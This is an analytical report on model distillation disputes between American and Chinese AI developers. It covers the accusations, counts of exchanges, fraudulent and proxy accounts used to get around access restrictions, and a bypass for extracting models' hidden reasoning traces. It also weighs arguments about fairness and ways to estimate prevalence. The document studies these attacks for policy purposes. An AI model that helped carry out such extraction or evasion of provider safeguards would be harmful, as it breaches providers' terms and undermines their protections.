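A US official, however, told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert concedes in Interconnects that it is hard to know how much the accused developers used Claude beyond what was traced to them, or how much they used other American models. Brand doesn't expect a paper to settle how much a better teacher helps, because a developer that ran the experiment would have to reveal how it had extracted the traces. Open researchers' failures to learn from stronger teachers may therefore be better evidence of what open researchers can do than of what Moonshot or DeepSeek can do.

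Lambert also accepts that copying can save a lot of time when a developer enters a new domain. For example, American developers were far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark. A copier with no suitable data could write some prompts, collect a leading model's answers and use them for a first round of SFT. Lambert puts the gain at "a few months on a specific domain". But leaders keep opening new domains, so a copier may be able to save this time repeatedly. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* makes the related argument, from an investor's perspective, that a stronger teacher model turns part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem.

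A few months can matter a great deal to the leader. In the worked example in the previous section, the leader made $700m if the copy arrived after 7 months and $280m if it arrived after 4. If distillation saved the copier those 3 months, the leader would lose $420m, even if the copier had done most of the work itself. The need for research and compute does more to limit who can copy than to reduce this loss. A developer that has to build most of the training process from nothing faces conditions close to those in which copying cost $900m and was unprofitable. One that already has the researchers and chips can add a rival's outputs for comparatively little.

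## The view that learning from rivals' models is ordinary competition

China's commerce ministry, many supporters of open-weight models and some critics of the leading American developers see nothing especially wrong with learning from a rival's model. They argue that companies in every industry study their competitors' products, and that a developer that saves months this way is just competing. They point out that distillation is common, that the developers accusing others of it trained their own models on other people's writing, that Chinese developers share methods and models in return, and that customers get cheaper AI. Few of them are neutral, since the ministry is defending Chinese companies and many of the American supporters sell chips, hosting or customisation for open models.

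### A neutral technique

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US security agencies' advisory on 9 September, the day after it appeared. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation "inherently a neutral technical method" that developers worldwide use, including American ones. The spokesperson said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that the United States was tying certain companies' interests to national security to suppress competition. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reported a promise of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext.

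American companies had earlier defended distillation in more careful terms. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir were among 25 companies and industry groups that signed an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary ways of developing models with misappropriation, and described distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. But they wrote that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and wanted governments to address those concerns through targeted legal and commercial measures.

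The letter came a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when officials in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. The signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, even though they sell mostly closed models (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the passage on legal and commercial measures in a reply Anthropic published. The letter does not specify which kinds of extraction are unlawful, so OpenAI, which accuses DeepSeek of free-riding, could sign alongside companies that want more freedom to distil.

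The dispute is therefore about how the companies gained access, and hardly about the technique itself. According to Associated Press (2026), the US agencies complained that Chinese companies send requests through multiple pathways "to gain unauthorized access", in breach of the providers' terms. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic likewise objects to the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts it says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used. The technique is neutral, as photocopying is, but a student who uses a forged pass to photocopy documents in a private archive has still done something wrong.

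The ministry's better argument is that some American companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair conditions on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. Anthropic's restriction leaves a developer in China with no honest way to become a customer. But lifting it would not remove the ban on training competing models, which also applies to American developers. Kevin Xu doubts that blocking distillation would hold China back, but in Interconnected he defends Anthropic's right to refuse service, comparing it to a local restaurant's. This defence is weaker if every leading provider sets similar terms, because a developer turned away by one cannot get a comparable product from another. Even then, unfair terms would justify challenging the contract but not lying about who is signing it.

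CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* reports that in July China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but if distillation is as ordinary as the ministry says, the ministry has little reason to deny it. As evidence of independent work, the ministry cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases. Mahmood had taken the same lag as evidence of copying, but release dates can't show whether a company copied. Moonshot said that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture, according to DW (2026), but the company could have made those improvements and also trained on Claude's outputs.

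Not every developer uses model-written text at every stage of training. Microsoft AI (2026) chose to use none when it pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and tried to remove any from the data it collected. But this is a weak counterexample, because rivals' outputs matter least in pre-training.

### Training on other people's writing

Many commentators mocked Anthropic when it accused the three Chinese developers in February. They pointed out that Anthropic had faced similar accusations over its own data, including a case about scraping Reddit, as Lichtenberg recounts. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from shadow libraries (online collections of pirated works). The authors received about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American developers defend their wider data collection as fair use, the doctrine in US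 copyright law that permits some copying without a licence.

A developer that says it owes novelists nothing because its model merely learned from their books has trouble explaining why a rival's model may not learn from its own model's answers. Companies that distill a rival's model can add that they usually pay for the answers, while most people whose writing was used to train Claude or ChatGPT received nothing. Sequoia Capital argues that no leading AI would exist without training on the open web.

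Critics are right that a developer is inconsistent if it defends training on scraped web text but condemns training on its own model's outputs. It could resolve this by accepting both practices or by rejecting both. If both are wrong, a novelist whose work was scraped has a complaint against the developer, and the developer still has one against a rival that copies its model, just as someone who once stole a bicycle can still object when their own is stolen. Critics who regard web scraping as theft therefore can't use it to show that distillation is harmless.

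The two cases also differ because a distiller opens an account and accepts the provider's terms, while a company that collects text from a public web page often hasn't agreed to anything. Paying for the answers doesn't override those terms, just as buying a cinema ticket doesn't give someone permission to film the screen. A distiller may also use the answers to build a direct substitute for the teacher model, though this difference is one of degree, since a model that writes articles can also compete with journalists.

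Anthropic's settlement with book authors is a closer parallel to its complaint against rivals than the general charge about web text. The authors objected that Anthropic took books from pirate libraries instead of buying and scanning copies, much as Anthropic objects to how its rivals obtained Claude's answers. Anyone who holds the settlement against Anthropic relies on the same distinction between training on something and obtaining it improperly.

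The accused developers have treated the original writers no better than their accusers have. A researcher at a Chinese developer told Xu how much he loved Common Crawl, the huge open collection of web pages that, by Xu's account, every developer started with. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* likewise acknowledges that the American company's datasets include material that intellectual property law may protect. A copier that trains on Claude's answers takes something from Anthropic but gives nothing to the people whose writing Anthropic used. The fairness argument therefore strengthens writers' claim to payment but does little to justify copying.

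### Inkling and the flow in both directions

The ministry also says that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The clearest example is Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The company pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on data generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The company says this step used a small fraction of the compute and that most went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts.

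Thinking Machines also drew on published research for Inkling. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, and Thinking Machines says that this part of the design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. The company learned from one Chinese developer's model and another's publications, and it disclosed both. It found a competitor's outputs a convenient place to start even though it was well funded. It had raised $2 billion before it had a product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

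By the company's figures, Inkling beat its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on one test and trailed it on another. It scored 63.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work in a command line, against Kimi's 51.3. With tools, it scored 46.0 per cent on the difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam, against Kimi's 50.2. Other developers can now learn from Inkling in turn. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests using it to teach smaller models, with a method that can match the two models' probabilities even if they split text into different tokens.

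Sequoia Capital describes this as a legal route from a Chinese model to a Western one, and suspects that it starts before the Chinese model. If Moonshot used Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, and some of them helped shape Kimi K2.5, a little of Claude's behaviour may have reached Inkling. Training on Claude's answers directly would have broken Anthropic's rules, but Thinking Machines needed no access to Claude and broke none of them. Outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, Inkling gained from Claude.

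Sequoia wants leading AI developers to sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries, and it invests in AI companies that would benefit. The developers could hold back their newest models and their most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. Companies like Thinking Machines could then pay a leading American developer for what they may now be getting indirectly through a Chinese competitor.

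Other American companies have used Chinese models too. Nvidia's product page for one of its small models, *Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B*, carries the line "Improved using Qwen". Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss to train a closed model codenamed Avocado, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*. Sequoia cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

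These examples support the ministry's claim that knowledge flows both ways, but not its charge of double standards. None of them shows Anthropic, OpenAI or Google training on a Chinese model's outputs, and Nvidia and Meta both signed the letter defending distillation. The leaders may well use methods from Chinese papers, though they publish too little about their training for anyone to measure how much this saves them. Moonshot and Alibaba chose to publish the Kimi and Qwen models that American companies used, whereas Anthropic had not offered Claude's outputs for training rivals. Publishing their own models does not give Chinese developers a right to those outputs.

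If American developers learn a good deal from Chinese weights and papers, they too would lose something under a broad ban on the exchange, and the United States would gain less from it. According to China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), nearly 200 American startups for this reason urged their government not to block access to Chinese open models.

### Lower prices and wider access

The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect the resulting competition to lower costs and spread the benefits of AI more widely. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

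The savings can be large. *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, by mtslive, describes a June paper by Thinking Machines and the investment firm Bridgewater in which a fine-tuned open model outperformed the leading closed models at a tenth of the price. But Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, and one such result doesn't show that customers could replace closed models for most of their work. Nvidia has an interest too. As Axios points out, it benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

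Amodei accepts much of this. In Anthropic's reply he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated banning open weights. He still wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation.

The benefits that the signatories describe come from open weights, which a developer can publish without copying anyone. A developer can also learn from rivals' models and keep the result closed, as Meta reportedly planned to do with Avocado. Defenders of unauthorised distillation can count lower prices in its favour only if they show that open models would be noticeably worse, later or more expensive without it. That claim conflicts with the argument that distillation adds little, which implies that blocking it would do customers little harm.

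Customers also lose if lower prices lead developers to build fewer new models. In the worked example from the section on investment, the sellers' combined income falls from $200m to $120m a month when the copy arrives, a fall of $640m in total over the remaining 8 months. Suppose customers save all of this through lower prices, and that without a copier they would have got $1,000m of value from the model beyond what they paid for it. Copying then raises their gain from each model to $1,640m.

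Customers are still worse off if copying causes developers to build fewer than about 61 of every 100 models they would otherwise have built, since 1,000 ÷ 1,640 is roughly 0.61. If customers would have got $3,000m of value from each model without a copier, the threshold rises to about 82 in 100. The more customers value new models, the smaller the fall in investment needed to cancel out the benefit of cheap copies.

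## How often developers train on rivals' outputs

Since January 2025, American developers and the US government have named eight Chinese companies that they accuse of distilling American models without permission. The head of one American developer has admitted that his company distilled another's models. Some accusers give exact counts, but none has published records that an outsider could check. Nobody can yet say what share of developers do this or how much it contributes to any model's training.

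### The accusations in date order

The dispute became public in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had done so.

OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs. The memo also covered other Chinese developers and university laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the way these groups used its models would be "highly beneficial" to anyone distilling a competitor. OpenAI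 could see the requests but not what was done with the answers, so its view concerns what the outputs would be useful for.

Google said in the same month that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. It called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers who wanted a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic then published counts for three Chinese developers on 23 February.

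In an April memo, the White House science office alleged that mostly Chinese entities were running distillation campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). By June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was citing the memo's allegation as something the government had "found". In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the administration accused the company of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

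Three more accusations came in September. The US security agencies named six companies in their joint advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* named one.

| Date | Who made the claim | About whom | Scale | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | David Sacks | DeepSeek | No count | None; Sacks said OpenAI had it |
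| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek, other Chinese developers and universities | No count reported | Description of accounts linked to DeepSeek staff |
| February 2026 | Google | Companies and researchers | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Google's account of its own monitoring |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Summary of account and network data |
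| 23 April 2026 | White House | Mostly Chinese entities | "Tens of thousands" of accounts | Official memo |
| 30 April 2026 | Elon Musk | Musk's own company, xAI | "Partly" distilled OpenAI's models | Testimony |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | About 28 million exchanges | Letter to two senators |
| July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | No count reported | Public statements |
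| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges | Lists of the models copied |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | About 190 million exchanges for the first five | Summary of each case |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot | 16,000 prompts in two days; 15,000 suspicious users in all | Description of the activity, but no basis for naming Moonshot |

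These eleven findings are not all independent. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies, so officials who make an accusation may be repeating a developer's claim without confirming it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI detected

Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges in the February total to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the subject of most of the political argument, therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the total.

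Anthropic has "high confidence" in all three attributions. It based them on matching network addresses and details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Claims this specific would be risky for a company to invent, which makes them more credible.

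The average account made only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach through ordinary use. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from the pattern across accounts, in which variations of one prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

By September the totals were much larger. The last column in this table divides each of Anthropic's totals by the number of days in its period, counting May to July as 92 days.

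| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek ranks third by total, but its daily traffic was more than three times Moonshot's average while Anthropic was counting. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's June letter had put Alibaba's total at about 28 million. The increase since then may include both new traffic and traffic from accounts Anthropic had missed, but Anthropic does not separate the two.

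Anthropic gave no totals for MiniMax or for SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for image recognition. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. Such purchases create no new traffic for Anthropic to count, so they could be common without appearing in any of these figures.

OpenAI's case against Moonshot involves far fewer prompts. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The small number of prompts does not make the case trivial, because the operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning rather than its ordinary replies.

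The attribution to Moonshot is the weak part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI was not sure that all the activity was connected, but said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of it. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding more information for security reasons. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on its outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

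OpenAI describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which does not necessarily mean that anyone trained a model on the results. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling to improve its own models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the peak, so those 16,000 prompts came too late to affect the version first released.

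### What the exchanges were for

An exchange is one request and one reply. Many of the exchanges Anthropic counted probably never became training examples, because the companies also used Claude for other work.

Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Moonshot's own model, Kimi, had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who were using its models for programming. A company might do this to collect training data, to give customers better answers than its own model could, or both.

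Other uses were further from distillation. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Z.ai, which used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. One company that Anthropic does not name sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways to extract Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed. Programming agents also inflate the count, because they send a new request at each step and can send dozens in one task.

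All of this broke Anthropic's rules, but only some of it supplied text for training a rival model, and Anthropic does not say how much.

The evidence that the companies trained on Claude's outputs also varies. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then start and monitor the training runs, so Anthropic could presumably follow the work in the conversations. Xiaomi replayed its customers' sessions through Claude and had Claude reconstruct the programming environments they took place in, which is hard to explain except as preparation for training. Anthropic also says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows what Alibaba did with the text.

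### MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model

Anthropic says it followed one campaign, by MiniMax, from data collection to the model's launch. It detected the traffic while MiniMax was still training the model. The requests focused on programming by AI agents and on using and coordinating software tools. Anthropic linked the accounts to MiniMax through details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans.

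It was during this campaign that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

A copier looking for the best teacher would behave like this, but so would many ordinary customers, who often try a new model on the day it comes out. The switch alone is therefore weak evidence of distillation. The narrow, repetitive prompts and the match with MiniMax's product plans are better evidence. Anthropic named neither the Claude model nor the MiniMax one, so outsiders can't check whether the finished model improved most at the tasks the traffic targeted.

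The security agencies separately allege that MiniMax distilled several Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model. They also say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software. They do not say whether the alleged distillation was the campaign that Anthropic watched.

In September Anthropic added that MiniMax had set up a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sold no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' conversations for training. That is plausible, but a reseller interested only in profit might also leave out Chinese models, because Chinese customers can already buy them directly.

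### The government's lists of copied models

The advisory of 8 September is the most detailed official document on the subject. For each company, the agencies list American models it allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted to improve. They accuse Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's programming and customer-service dialogue, and the Shanghai developer StepFun of using 2025 models from Anthropic and OpenAI to improve its Step 4 model. Z.ai had allegedly distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

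The lists contain mistakes and oddities. CyberScoop counts 18 models under Moonshot, but two of the names, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, refer to the same Google model. Another entry, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, and the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, counts distillation from such models as authorised.

The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before most of the 12 existed, and one of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until September 2025. DeepSeek could have used newer models to train later updates to V3 and R1, but that would not explain how it used Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. These inconsistencies don't disprove the basic charge, but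 they suggest that the agencies combined material from several sources without checking it closely.

They also allege that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the White House had claimed in July. Anthropic's September account does not confirm this. In it, Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable line of Claude models, and does not mention Fable in connection with Moonshot. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. Anthropic may have left details out, but it was better placed than anyone to support the government's claim.

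Whether distillation is the core of the companies' strategy or a supplement depends on what else they trained on. The agencies call it the core because of the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication, but scale alone can't establish this. Billions of tokens could make up most of a developer's fine-tuning data and still be a tiny part of the trillions it used in pre-training.

The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

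### Copying between American companies

The clearest admission concerns two American developers. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, testified on 30 April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said the practice was general. His testimony about xAI is stronger evidence than any of the accusations because it reflects badly on his own company, although "partly" could mean almost any amount. His claim about other developers deserves less weight, because it makes xAI's conduct look normal and he has no special access to rivals' training data.

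The table lists no accusations of copying against xAI or any other American developer. The security agencies mention xAI's Grok models only as models that others have distilled. This may be partly because copying by American developers is harder to detect. A Chinese developer that uses Claude breaks Anthropic's regional rules whatever its purpose, while an American rival can open an account under its own name and look like any other heavy customer. The American accusers also have more to gain politically from accusing Chinese companies, and an American rival may also be a paying customer.

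Developers disclose a lot of distillation when nobody forbids it, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) draws on developers' technical reports and finds distillation widespread in the post-training of the year's leading models. One example is Google's Gemma 3, which was distilled from a larger model. But a developer that published the same details about a rival's closed model would be documenting its own breach of contract, so the lack of such disclosures in technical reports is very weak evidence that developers don't distill rivals' closed models.

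The denials, such as the Chinese commerce ministry's in July, are no easier to test. One of Microsoft AI's design principles for MAI-Thinking-1 was that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", though the company acknowledged that imitation through distillation is faster. If Microsoft followed this principle, Musk's generalisation has at least one exception.

### Models that call themselves Claude

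Outsiders can check a finished model for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. ignacyr (2026) wrote in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude 15 per cent of the time. A personal blog is a weak source, but other people have noticed the same behaviour in several Chinese models.

A model could pick up Claude's name in several ways. Its developer might have trained it on Claude's answers, or built it from a dataset or open-weight model that already contained some of Claude's text. The public web also has many conversations in which Claude gives its name.

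Anthropic's September allegations suggest another possible reason why "Kimi" called itself Claude. If Moonshot was passing some customers' requests to Claude, Claude may have written those answers. The blogger was writing on 26 July, the day before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, so until then testers could only use K3 through a service run by someone else. A tester who runs the downloaded weights can rule this explanation out.

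Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is an even chance that a developer trained a model on Claude's answers. Suppose also that 60 per cent of models trained on those answers sometimes call themselves Claude, compared with 20 per cent of other models. If the observer sees the model call itself Claude, the probability that it was trained on Claude's answers rises to 75 per cent. If the observer doesn't see this, the probability falls only to 33 per cent, partly because a careful developer can delete the name from the data before training.

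The 15 per cent figure doesn't mean that 15 per cent of K3's training data came from Claude. A few thousand examples about the model's identity could strongly affect how it introduces itself, while a million programming solutions might not affect this at all. It is even harder to identify the teacher from a model's abilities, since the strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert adds that open-weight models are now good enough for developers to improve their own models without using Claude or GPT.

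"Stolen Thoughts", as a paper published in August 2026 by eight researchers from seven institutions is known, showed that outsiders could recover reasoning traces that leading American models were supposed to hide. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the research suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to do this, and it also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, told The Stack that it would be a big deal if any developer could get this reasoning and train on it. But an author also said that the observations are consistent with distillation and do not prove it.

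The paper shows that the weakness existed, and its authors have no commercial stake like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It makes the two companies' later claims about Moonshot more believable, because both companies describe the extraction of hidden reasoning. Evidence about who used the weakness still comes mainly from the companies' private logs. OpenAI says other developers' models had the same weakness, so more companies may have lost reasoning traces than have reported it.

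### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Published figures are not enough to calculate how often developers train on rivals' outputs. The counts include only activity that someone detected and chose to disclose, and no one has published a suitable total to divide them by.

People asking how common distillation is may also want different figures: the share of developers that train on the outputs of rivals' closed models, the share of a model's training examples that came from a rival, or the share of requests to Claude that come from copiers. These could differ widely. For example, nine in ten developers might train on rivals' outputs, while those outputs make up 2 per cent of their fine-tuning data and copiers send one in a thousand of the requests to Claude.

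The counts also don't show whether copying is increasing. Anthropic's published total rose from over 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September. It would have published about the same totals if it caught everything both times and copying grew twelvefold, or if the true volume was 200 million in both periods and the share it caught rose from 8 to 95 per cent.

Proxy services resell access to many customers, which makes it hard to tell which requests to count. Anthropic found that one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September it reported that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigned every request from an account to one company would overcount that company's requests and miss those of the others.

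Ecologists have a way to estimate the size of a population that they can only partly see. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If the catches contain *a* and *b* fish and *m* appear in both, the estimated population is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

In September the agencies named six companies and Anthropic named seven, with five on both lists. This gives an estimated total of 6 × 7 / 5 = 8.4 companies, barely more than the eight already named. The calculation assumes that the lists were drawn up independently, but Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so a company on one list was more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. Both lists also cover only Chinese companies, so this method can't estimate how many developers elsewhere, such as xAI, train on rivals' outputs.

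### Records that would give a rate

Training records would be the most direct evidence of how often developers train on rivals' outputs. For each model, an auditor would need the number of tokens used in each stage of training, broken down by who or what wrote them. If a developer fine-tuned a model on 10 billion tokens and 500 million came from a rival's closed model, the rival's share would be 5 per cent. By checking a random sample of developers, including American ones, auditors could also estimate how many use rivals' outputs at all. Microsoft and Thinking Machines already publish some information about the sources of their data, but developers that volunteer it are likely to be those with the least to hide.

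Providers could use their own logs to estimate a different rate, the share of accounts used for copying. A provider would draw accounts at random, rather than investigating only suspicious ones, and examine each equally closely. If it checked 1,000 accounts and found 3 copiers, its estimate would be 0.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.9 per cent. It would need a much larger sample to narrow this range. It should also report the copiers' share of requests, because a few accounts can generate most of the traffic.

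Such a sample would still miss copiers whose requests looked ordinary. To estimate how many, a provider could hire a team to run mock distillation campaigns without warning its investigators. If the investigators caught 20 of 50 mock campaigns, their detection rate would be about 40 per cent, and eight real detections would suggest about 20 real campaigns. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the mock campaigns resembled real ones, and the team would have to guess at the methods of copiers that nobody has caught.

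## How often secrets and ideas move through staff, stolen files and publications

A provider's logs of requests to its model don't show what a researcher remembers after changing jobs or what an engineer copied onto a laptop. Evidence about these channels comes mostly from lawsuits, a criminal trial and how quickly rivals rebuild one another's inventions, and it is too patchy to show how often secrets and ideas move this way.

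### What people carry between employers

Researchers learn which methods work and which fail, and they can use much of this knowledge in a new job without taking any files. Suppose five approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $20m to test. A developer that tests them one at a time will spend an average of $60m to find the one that works. If a new hire remembers that three of the approaches failed, the average drops to $30m. This saving is a spillover because the former employer paid for the failed tests.

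Staff movement doesn't consistently help the developers that are behind. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but Epoch AI notes that the richest developers often poach from everyone else. It estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for lower prices in China. It also says most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore spread know-how through the industry without changing which companies lead.

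### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, and nearly all went to OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information.

The allegations against the eight varied widely, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). One engineer, Xuechen Li, allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Another allegedly copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting about the company's plans. Two admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. After starting at OpenAI, one tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres. xAI didn't claim that two others had taken anything.

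Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new complaint. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, xAI had to show that it had trade secrets, that it took reasonable steps to protect them, and that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed or used them by improper means. Lin found no factual claims in the complaint suggesting that OpenAI had induced the alleged thefts, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Lin wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation." Two of the former employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took the files, but Lin found this insufficient.

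Some American states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job, but California does not. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator, explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that the state's courts think allowing this argument would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a ban on joining a competitor, which California policy doesn't permit. Lin also noted that a company could otherwise be sued whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from an old job, even if the company never used them.

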